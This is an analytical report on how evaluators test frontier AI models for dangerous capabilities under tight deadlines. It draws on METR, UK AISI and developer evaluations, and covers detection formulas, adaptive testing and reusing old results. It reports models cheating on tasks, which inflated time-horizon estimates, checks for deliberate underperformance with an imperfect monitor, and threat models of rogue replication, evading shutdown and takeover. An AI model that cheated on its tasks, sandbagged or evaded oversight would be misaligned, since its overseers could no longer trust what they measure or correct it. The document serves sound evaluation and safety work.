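METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR deliberately used a minimal set of 38 software tasks, and the model generally did better on them than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks.

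METR had other evidence for this. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. The results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. This evidence is weaker than failure on all 38 tasks would have been, because a better prompt might have fixed some of the errors. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

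Tasks that are hard for current models don't stay hard for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a team builds tasks four times as long as the current time horizon, models will have an even chance of solving them after two doublings, or about seven months.

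In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR set out to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It then picked five tasks relevant to those questions. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning. These are very different parts of research, and a model could easily be much better at one than the other. Three weeks earlier, METR had used both tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, along with a task in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report.

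Five tasks can't settle either claim. The claim about acceleration during development is about Anthropic's recent history, so testing the new model can't settle it alone. Anthropic relied on internal measures, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. An evaluator who writes down the claims before choosing tests can see which ones depend on the developer's data and ask for that data before the testing window opens.

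The speedrun has an advantage over pass-or-fail tasks because a stronger model can keep improving its time. In September, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying primarily on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. This is a quick way to compare two models, but it doesn't give an upper bound on capability, and it depends heavily on one task.

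### How severe the tests should be

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical model for deciding which levels of difficulty to test. It orders tests by y, the severity of the danger each can detect. The AI model's true level of danger is y_t, the capability threshold is y\*, and the sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y.

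Tests above y_t always come back negative, because the model can't do what they require. Tests below y\* can't show that it has crossed the threshold. That leaves the tests in between, and the chance that they detect the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y\* to y_t.

The formula comes from dividing the range between y\* and y_t into thin slices of width du. The tests in one slice miss with probability 1 − r(u)du. The evaluation misses the crossing only if the tests in every slice miss, so these probabilities multiply, and their product approaches the exponential as the slices get thinner. The formula has the same shape as the detection curve for days of testing, with severity in place of time.

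If r is 0.5 and the model is two units past the threshold, the integral is 1 and the detection probability is 63%. Halving r lowers the integral to 0.5 and the detection probability to 39%. Leaving half the range untested has the same effect.

Bova and colleagues show how much a gap can matter. They use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. When each set covers the whole scale evenly, even the weaker one has less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. They then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The stronger set's chance of missing the crossing is still only about 10%, but the weaker set's rises to about 40%.

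The tests are least likely to catch a model that has just crossed the threshold. When r is 0.5, they have only a 10% chance of catching one that is 0.2 units past it. They also tend to understate a model's capability. For a model high on the scale, the highest level they detect is on average about 1/r below the true level, which is two units when r is 0.5.

The invented team can use the formula to compare ways of placing its cyber tests. In this example, the threshold is at level 5, and the team has a total sensitivity of 1.5 to spread over the levels above it. The table gives the chance of detecting that the threshold has been crossed.

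| Where the team puts its tests | Model at 5.5 | Model at 6 | Model at 7 | Model at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All between 5 and 6 | 53% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Evenly from 5 to 8 | 22% | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| All between 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Tests just above the threshold do at least as well as the alternatives in every column, because they can catch any model that has gone past them. If the release decision depends only on whether the model has crossed the threshold, the team should put most of its effort into these tests. The drawback is that the team won't learn how far past the threshold the model is. If all its tests were between levels 5 and 6, it couldn't tell a model at level 6 from one at level 8, which may need stronger safeguards.

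Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to balance severe tests against tests near the current estimated frontier. If evaluators test only around the level that models seem to have reached, their estimates fall further behind over time, because each starts from an earlier estimate that was already too low. If they watch only a distant threshold, they see no trend towards it and may be unprepared when a model reaches it. They may also miss harms possible below that threshold.

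This advice is about building a set of tests over several years. During a ten-day window, a team can only choose from tests that already exist. It would probably do best to spend most of its runs on tests just above the threshold, and keep a few for tests at the previous model's level and a few for the most severe tests.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. It measures danger on a single scale, but a biological attack needs several skills, and a model may be expert in one and very poor at another. A team could use a separate scale for each step of the threat model, though it would then have fewer tests per scale. The formula also assumes no false positives, but a model that cheats on its tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can produce them.

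The sensitivity r is also hard to estimate from published results, as Bova and colleagues concluded after looking at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Even if a team could estimate r for each test, it couldn't safely add the figures up, because a broken scaffold makes all the tests miss the capability at the same time. The formula is useful for comparing plans, but a team shouldn't report its output as the actual detection probability.

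### Getting an answer from fewer items

Many tests consist of hundreds of short questions, and a strong model gets the easy ones right almost every time. The evaluator learns very little from each of those answers. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, measures how much. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

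P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

and one answer provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about θ. This is highest when P is 50%. An item that the model gets right 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating item that it gets right half the time.

Adaptive testing chooses questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier responses. In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), the evaluator gives the model ten starting questions and estimates its ability. The evaluator then asks the remaining question that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The paper's method also uses the length of the model's reasoning, and needs fewer questions than a method based only on whether answers are right or wrong.

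Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adaptive tests drawn from a bank of 2,815 medical questions reached a set level of precision after 58.3 questions on average, a cut of 97.9%. With an even looser precision target, the results still had a correlation of 0.96 with true ability. Nobody knows a real model's true ability, so that figure presumably comes from simulated answers. Pilditch cites a reduction of up to 90% for the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025).

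Evaluators can also skip whole benchmarks and predict the missing scores from the ones they run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this on 27 models, using only results from models released before each one. The median error was 9.20 points after one benchmark, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. These medians understate the error on skipped benchmarks, because each benchmark the evaluator ran counts as a zero error. If a model has 25 scores and the evaluator ran ten of the benchmarks, 40% of the errors are zero, and the median is roughly the 17th percentile of the errors on the skipped benchmarks.

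How far a benchmark can be shortened is less predictable for agentic tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses public results to work out what share of a benchmark's tasks was enough to compare agents reliably. It was 15% for AppWorld but 90% for SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are to fix real software bugs. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. When the comparison used a ten-point threshold, 35% was enough. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and also found no share of tasks that is safe for every benchmark.

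### When to stop repeating a test

Evaluators often repeat every item the same number of times, even when the results stabilised long before the last repeat. Pilditch, who works at UK AISI, built a tool called optstop that ends the repeats early. It tracks the score's credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability, given the data and the statistical model. By default, testing stops when the interval is narrower than a set width, or when more data barely narrows it.

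Pilditch tried this in nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each and a target width of 0.05. The tool would have removed between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would have removed the most runs with continuous scores, about 95% on average, compared with 73% with pass-or-fail scores. This gives test designers who expect short windows a reason to award partial credit.

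These are errors in an average, but a dangerous capability evaluation is usually meant to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. A model that always solves one dangerous item out of 200 and fails the rest has an average score of 0.005, which is smaller than an error of 0.006. The nine settings also covered maths, science, general knowledge and writing rather than dangerous capabilities, with models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

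Stopping early is riskiest when the model never seems to succeed, because a run of failures looks very consistent. In a simplified calculation for a single task, if the evaluator starts with no view about the success rate, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 failures in a row. But a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has an even chance of failing that many times in a row, and an attacker who can retry hundreds of times could make good use of that model.

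Optstop has a safeguard for this case. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be narrower than 0.01. In the simplified calculation, that takes 348 failures and reduces the chance of missing the model with a 1% success rate to 3%. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Running 348 attempts is practical for a quick question but probably not for an agentic task that takes hours.

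The tool also requires items to be in random order and statistically interchangeable within each group. Adaptive item selection can violate those conditions, so a team that combines the two methods shouldn't simply trust the result.

### Short versions tuned on older models

Most methods for choosing a small set of tasks rely on how earlier models performed on them, which is a problem when the new model is much stronger. Suppose a bank has 200 tasks, 20 of which no earlier model could solve. Those 20 don't separate the earlier models from each other, so a method that selects for informative tasks drops them, even though they are the most likely to reveal a new capability. If the new model can solve 15 of the 20, the shortened test won't show it.

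Item response theory has a related weakness. If the model gets every item in the short version right, the answers alone can't yield a finite estimate of its ability, because a higher estimate always fits them better. The item difficulties may also be wrong, since they were estimated from models that found different things hard. Ling and colleagues note that after a large jump in performance, subsets chosen using past results may lose their advantage over random sampling.

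A team can protect itself by keeping the unsolved tasks in every short version and adding a random sample of the rest. Ling and colleagues also suggest testing short versions on newly released models and updating them when they stop covering what those models can do. Official guidance doesn't settle how much a team may cut tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations are good practice an open research question, and its guide leaves detailed advice on agentic evaluations to other documents.

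Cutting the number of items doesn't always save days, because an adaptive test has to wait for one result before choosing the next item. The wait hardly matters for questions that take seconds, but each of the invented team's agentic tasks takes six hours. The team has 0.8 of a working day for its full cyber runs, or about 24 hours if the machines work overnight. Choosing tasks one at a time would give it four runs. With twenty machines, it could run a batch of twenty, read the results, then choose and run a second batch of twenty with time to spare.

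In the first batch, the team might use twelve runs on tasks just above the threshold, four on tasks at the previous model's level and four on tasks that no model has solved. If nothing dangerous turns up, it could put sixteen of the next twenty runs just above the threshold, for a total of 28 there. The table compares this plan with spreading the forty runs evenly over four difficulty levels. It assumes the model has the same chance of success on every attempt just above the threshold.

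| Model's success rate just above the threshold | Chance of at least one success in 28 runs | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 40% |
| 1% | 25% | 10% |

Concentrating the runs helps most with capabilities that show up once in ten or twenty attempts. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred, the team will probably miss the capability whether it concentrates the runs or spreads them out.

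## Reusing results from earlier checkpoints, earlier models and the developer

The invented team can fit forty cyber runs into its window only because it already has the tasks, the scaffold and some record of how hard each task is. Nobody could build those in ten days. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest simulated company network, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Every short evaluation therefore reuses earlier material, and the team has to decide which of it to trust for a new model.

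### What carries over

Task suites and human baselines carry over best because they don't depend on the model being tested. METR measured most of the human completion times used in its time horizon estimates by having contractors do the tasks, and it can reuse those times for each new model.

Evaluators can usually reuse a scaffold too, but a new model may come with an interface that affects how the scaffold runs. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting that METR's scaffold normally relied on, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, and found that the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million. If the limit had stayed the same, the new model might have run out of tokens earlier than its predecessors and looked weaker than it was.

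Tests also change between models. Anthropic updated its virology test before evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 on the new version. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 on the old version and scored 0.59 when rerun on the new one. Mythos 5.1 therefore looks slightly better than Mythos 5 if an evaluator reuses the old score, and slightly worse if the evaluator reruns Mythos 5 on the new test. Anthropic considers differences of this size unimportant, but they could matter near a threshold.

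Reusing an earlier model's capability scores requires an argument that they still apply, because the new model may be more capable. If a weaker model crossed a threshold, a stronger one probably has too, and Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly for this reason. A finding that a stronger model has no capability above the threshold also applies to a weaker one. But evaluators testing a new frontier model usually want to apply such a finding from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is harder to justify.

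Results about safeguards and behaviour seldom carry over. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a second stage of training, after pretraining, that teaches models to write code, solve science problems, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Changes at this stage can alter how a model behaves even if pretraining stays the same.

For example, an evaluator who assumed from results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that cheating barely affects time horizon estimates would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found 14 real cases of cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes would have raised its time horizon only from about 2.75 hours to 3.8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success raised the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

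Some tests yield both a capability result and a refusal result. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, using both the fully trained model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. An evaluator might learn something about a closely related model from the capability result, but the refusals apply only to the model that Anthropic tested.

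| Material from earlier work | Reuse | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and human completion times | Usually | Both models faced the same version |
| Scaffold | Usually | The new model can solve a few tasks its predecessor solved |
| A finding that a weaker model crossed a threshold | Usually | The threshold has the same definition |
| A clean result from an earlier model or checkpoint | Only with an argument | Margin below the threshold, changes in training, a small common set |
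| The developer's scores | Only with an argument | A sample of reruns |
| Refusals, cheating and other behaviour | Seldom | Rerun on the final checkpoint |

### Comparing an early checkpoint with the final one

Developers often hand over an early checkpoint and the final one some days later. The team can keep most of its early results if it reruns a small set of items on the final checkpoint, with the same scaffold and limits, and finds no important change.

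Testers should compare the checkpoints item by item. If a share d of the n items changes outcome, with about as many changing each way, the difference in score has a standard error of about √(d/n). For 200 short questions of which 20% change, the 95% interval is about ±6 percentage points. It would be about ±10 points if each checkpoint were tested on a separate random sample of 200 questions and got half of them right. For 20 agentic tasks of which 30% change, the interval is about ±24 points, so a small set of long tasks can reveal only a very large change in the average score.

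Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate the problem. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer one completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, while the earlier one completed it in three. If the two were equally able, the newer checkpoint would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. This result is better evidence of a real change and suggests that a common set should include dangerous tasks that the early checkpoint failed.

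Suppose the invented team has finished its forty cyber runs when the final checkpoint arrives, and has its twenty machines for one more six-hour slot. It could use twelve runs on tasks just above the threshold and eight on tasks that the early checkpoint solved about half the time. If the final checkpoint now succeeds 10% of the time just above the threshold, twelve runs have a 72% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 95% for the 28 runs in the original plan. If it solves all eight of the other tasks, the team should discard the old score, because a model with a 50% success rate would do that only once in 256 times. The team should write down such rules before it sees the results.

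METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how difficult it can be to reuse results from earlier checkpoints. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that the second was final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR shared a draft report with OpenAI on 14 November, and the main results in the published report date from after the bug notice. The early work still had some value, because METR had read failed runs from the first checkpoint and found tasks that were broken for any model.

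Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For Mythos 5.1, its biology red teamers (experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities) generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic calls representative, but its automated tests for novel weapons used the final version. The system card's summary of the risk section says that all the evaluations used the final checkpoint, which doesn't match the card's later account. Anyone who reuses a score from a system card should find out which checkpoint produced it.

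An early checkpoint may also be only slightly behind the released model. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later assessment. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay inferred from METR's graph that this and another model were earlier or later checkpoints of public models. The gaps were 1.6 to 1.7 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This is an outsider's reading of a graph, and the gap in a single area such as cyber could be larger than the gap on a general index.

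### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR gave an unusually explicit argument for carrying a clean result from one model to the next. The argument covered only two threat models. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model gets and keeps the resources to run independently of humans and evades shutdown. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons or persuasion, so a team working on those threats couldn't have relied on its conclusion.

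METR started from the finding in its GPT-5 report that further incremental development was unlikely to create either danger. It defined "incremental" as a capability gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change to the model's architecture, tools or access. METR therefore had to show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met this definition. It acknowledged that the definition is somewhat circular, because it uses the size of a capability gain to predict capability, and said it would define future forecasts by inputs such as calendar time and computing power.

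METR then estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate fell between two trend lines from METR's earlier work, one with time horizons doubling every seven months and the other every four months. An interval that wide would be consistent with many trends. But the comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than the interval suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models faced similar ones.

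Next, METR looked for reasons why the result might be far too low:

- Removing seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It raised GPT-5's by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the models hardly changed.
- Removing those tasks and also counting cheating as success gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.
- OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's, with an estimated time horizon below one hour.
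- The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, as GPT-5 had.
- METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. Its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning, so it could have missed some.

METR then projected the trend forward. It sampled many plausible combinations of the model's current time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, and moved the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had used similar models internally before release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as the worst case. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR believed that most reasonable projection methods would give results below 20 hours.

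Finally, METR considered what those hours implied about harm. It expected that, even at 20 hours, models would fail at least half the time on larger software projects and be less capable in messy real-world conditions than on its tests. It reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation, since reviewing AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR concluded that the risk of AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over the next six months was very low.

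Parts of the argument relied on developer assurances, which METR collected through a checklist and did not verify.

| Claim METR needed | METR's own evidence | Assurance from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model was a normal step up from GPT-5 | Time horizon and long projects | The results fitted the increase in training compute |
| The tests did not greatly understate it | Other scaffolds, broken tasks removed, cheating counted as success | OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
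| The model did not hide its abilities | 81 transcripts | No suppression of relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work or security at OpenAI | Its low reliability on long tasks | Some human oversight of security-critical functions, and no reliance on the model for critical safety work |
| 20 hours was a reasonable upper bound | Several years of results | Confidential information about METR's assumptions |

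METR could partly check the first three assurances against its own runs, but readers cannot assess the confidential information behind the 20-hour bound. METR sent its questions within a day of getting access, and OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November, four days before METR shared its draft. A team that plans to rely on assurances should send its questions on the first day or earlier.

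### How the forecast turned out

The forecast covered OpenAI's models, and those that METR measured in the following months stayed under the bound. On a revised task suite, METR's time horizon estimates as of March 2026 were about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026). GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had more than twice its time horizon, although some of the increase may come from the revised suite.

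Evaluators can't compare figures from two suites directly. Dropping just seven tasks had changed one estimate by 28%, and revising the suite could have had a larger effect. But the February figure would have to be too low by a factor of 2.3 for the true value to exceed 13 hours 25 minutes, so the forecast probably held for that model on either suite.

The original suite might not have been able to show a failure. To estimate the longest time horizon it could measure, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical model. That model had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks, so a real model at the worst-case level would have been close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

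Another company's model came much closer to the bound. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, two months before the date of the 13-hour worst case. This is a reason not to apply one developer's trend to another's model, though it doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came after the forecast period, and METR did not consider any of its three estimates for that model robust.

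The forecast therefore did well on the number that could be checked. But this is one success over about half a year, and it doesn't directly test METR's further claim that models with time horizons below 20 hours pose little risk of takeover.

### Relying on the developer's results

By September 2026, METR was relying much more on developers' information. Its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 had not established an upper bound, so it had none to reuse when Claude Mythos 5.1 arrived twelve weeks later. Instead, METR relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores, staff interview and questionnaire answers, which covered control factors as well as capabilities. It supplemented these with a few tests of its own, run over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible.

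Reusing the developer's results makes good use of a short window, since no outside team could run 212 benchmarks properly in ten days. Developers also know things that no outside test can measure, such as how much their own staff use a model. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists similarity to previous generations of models among the kinds of evidence Anthropic shared, and the developer is best placed to supply it.

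The weakness is that all the scores come from one source. If each score has an independent random error of 5 points, averaging 212 scores reduces the error to about 0.3. But if Anthropic's set-up makes every score 3 points too low, the average is also 3 points too low, however many benchmarks there are. A poor scaffold or an overcautious checkpoint could cause this without any dishonesty.

A team can look for such errors by rerunning a sample. If 11 of the 212 scores were wrong, rerunning 20 chosen at random would catch at least one of them about two times in three. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends a more targeted approach, noting that assessors commonly replicate results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Assessors may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the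 scoring rules, which are often difficult to get, according to the report. Reviewing the developer's methods without rerunning any tests is quicker, but it can't catch mistakes in how the developer carried them out.

Evaluators would probably do best to rerun a few randomly chosen results, to estimate how common errors are, and a few of the results that the decision depends on, to catch errors in them. Both sets should include at least some runs with the evaluator's own scaffold, since repeating the developer's procedure exactly can reproduce its errors.

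Relying on developer information can also make an assessment harder for the public to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not tied to a release, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the existence of redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

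### Rules on when old results still count

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice has the most detailed rule. A developer can rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known differences in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions doesn't need independent external evaluation. A new frontier model will generally fail the benchmark condition because it is more capable than its predecessor, so the rule is mainly useful for smaller models.

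Anthropic publishes a system card with each release that explains whether the new model changes the conclusions of its latest risk report. For models that do not advance the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic may leave out slow work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. The invented team used the same value-of-information reasoning to divide its days.

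The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risks. It covers incremental updates when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The developer can detect an unexpected gain only by testing, so even a routine update needs some quick tests.

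The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also sets alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to build reuse into a testing schedule, but the alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level to allow for the fastest progress that might happen between rounds.

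### How a clean result expired in cyber

On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network, a clean result from an earlier model would have misled an evaluator about newer ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design.

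GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, was also faster and cheaper to run. According to Constantin, its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI had released it. The network used for the tests had taken five months to build, but it provided a result within four working days.

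These results don't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. But an evaluator who assumed that GPT-6 Astra would fail because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would have been wrong about what Astra could do under those conditions.

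Long attacks can produce such sudden changes because the model has to complete every step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that each step succeeds or fails independently and the model cannot retry. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the attack 3% of the time, and one with a 99% chance completes it 72% of the time. Real models can retry, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows why an evaluator should also record how far each failed run got. A model that fails at the last step is much closer to the threshold than one that fails at the first, even though both score zero.

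A cheap comparison on existing tasks would probably have revealed the jump. The security company Irregular ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own tests, some of which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
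| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Twenty runs on the easy tasks would be enough to tell the two models apart. If a team decided in advance to reject reuse after eight or more successes, it would wrongly reject reuse less than 1% of the time for a model with a 14% success rate, and wrongly accept it about 1% of the time for a model with a 63% rate. These figures assume independent runs with the same chance of success. Twenty runs on the elite tasks would have shown no difference, so a common set of only the hardest tasks would have missed the change.

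OpenAI had noticed it too, and announced before the release that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber. One way for a model to reach this threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An evaluator could have asked OpenAI whether its preliminary results for Astra differed markedly from the previous model's, and the answer would have settled whether to reuse earlier results.

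### A break in the pretraining trend

METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on the trend continuing, and METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. OpenAI has since published data on pretraining loss that may show such a break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training.

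*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, nine months bring more improvement than five years did at the old one. The break came about three months after METR's forecast, within the six months the forecast covered.

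The cause of the jump is disputed. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the jump doesn't show that research has become faster. Either way, an evaluator who extrapolated from the earlier models would have been wrong. gw's explanation is also a reason to ask the developer whether it has resumed scaling up pretraining, since the company would know.

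A break in loss doesn't necessarily mean an equal break in dangerous capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why two general capability indices show no such break. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. It says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

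Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could greatly improve a model's hacking or research skills during reinforcement learning without changing that loss. Evaluators can treat a break in the loss trend as a reason to retest, but an unbroken trend isn't enough to justify skipping a test.

### When a clean result can carry over

These cases suggest a basic requirement for carrying a clean result from one model to the next. The old evaluation must have left a margin below the threshold, and the margin must be larger than any plausible gain since then. If U is the highest time horizon that the old evidence leaves plausible, T is the threshold and d is the doubling time, the old result remains usable for

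t < d × log₂(T/U)

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, U was 350 minutes, the top of METR's interval. The following results use METR's 20-hour bound as a cautious stand-in for the threshold. The last column subtracts two months, to match METR's allowance for similar models that a developer might already have been using internally.

| Doubling time | Months before the result expires | With two months subtracted |
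|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 months | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| 3.6 months | 6.4 | 4.4 |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's most recent estimate, progress would use up the margin in a little over six months, or in less than five with the two months subtracted. The calculation requires a value for U. METR had none for Claude Mythos 5, and a zero score on Zero Energy doesn't provide one unless the evaluator knows how close the model came.

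The formula also assumes steady growth, so the team needs evidence that the new model is not an exception. It should ask the developer what changed in the model's design, tools, training methods and computing power, and whether any internal results were surprising. It should then run a common set of tasks from the threat model, at several levels of difficulty, on the final checkpoint. If the developer reports a large change or the common set shows a jump, the team should test the threat from scratch. If the developer won't answer, the team can still use the common set but should require a wider margin.

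In the invented case, the team kept two days for AI research in case it had set p, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, too low. If it had tested the previous model four months ago and found it well below the threshold, it could now spend half a day running a common set of tasks and, if no score has risen sharply, move the other 1.5 days to cyber and biology. On the earlier illustrative figures, that would avert about 1.3 more units of expected loss from those two threats. It would also add expected loss from AI research, by 0.2 units if the true p is 0.02, 1.1 if it is 0.10 and 3.4 if it is 0.30. The swap lowers total expected loss only if p is below about 0.12, so the common set has to include tasks on which a model with a p of 0.30 would probably do noticeably better than the previous model.

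## How limited elicitation lowers measured capability

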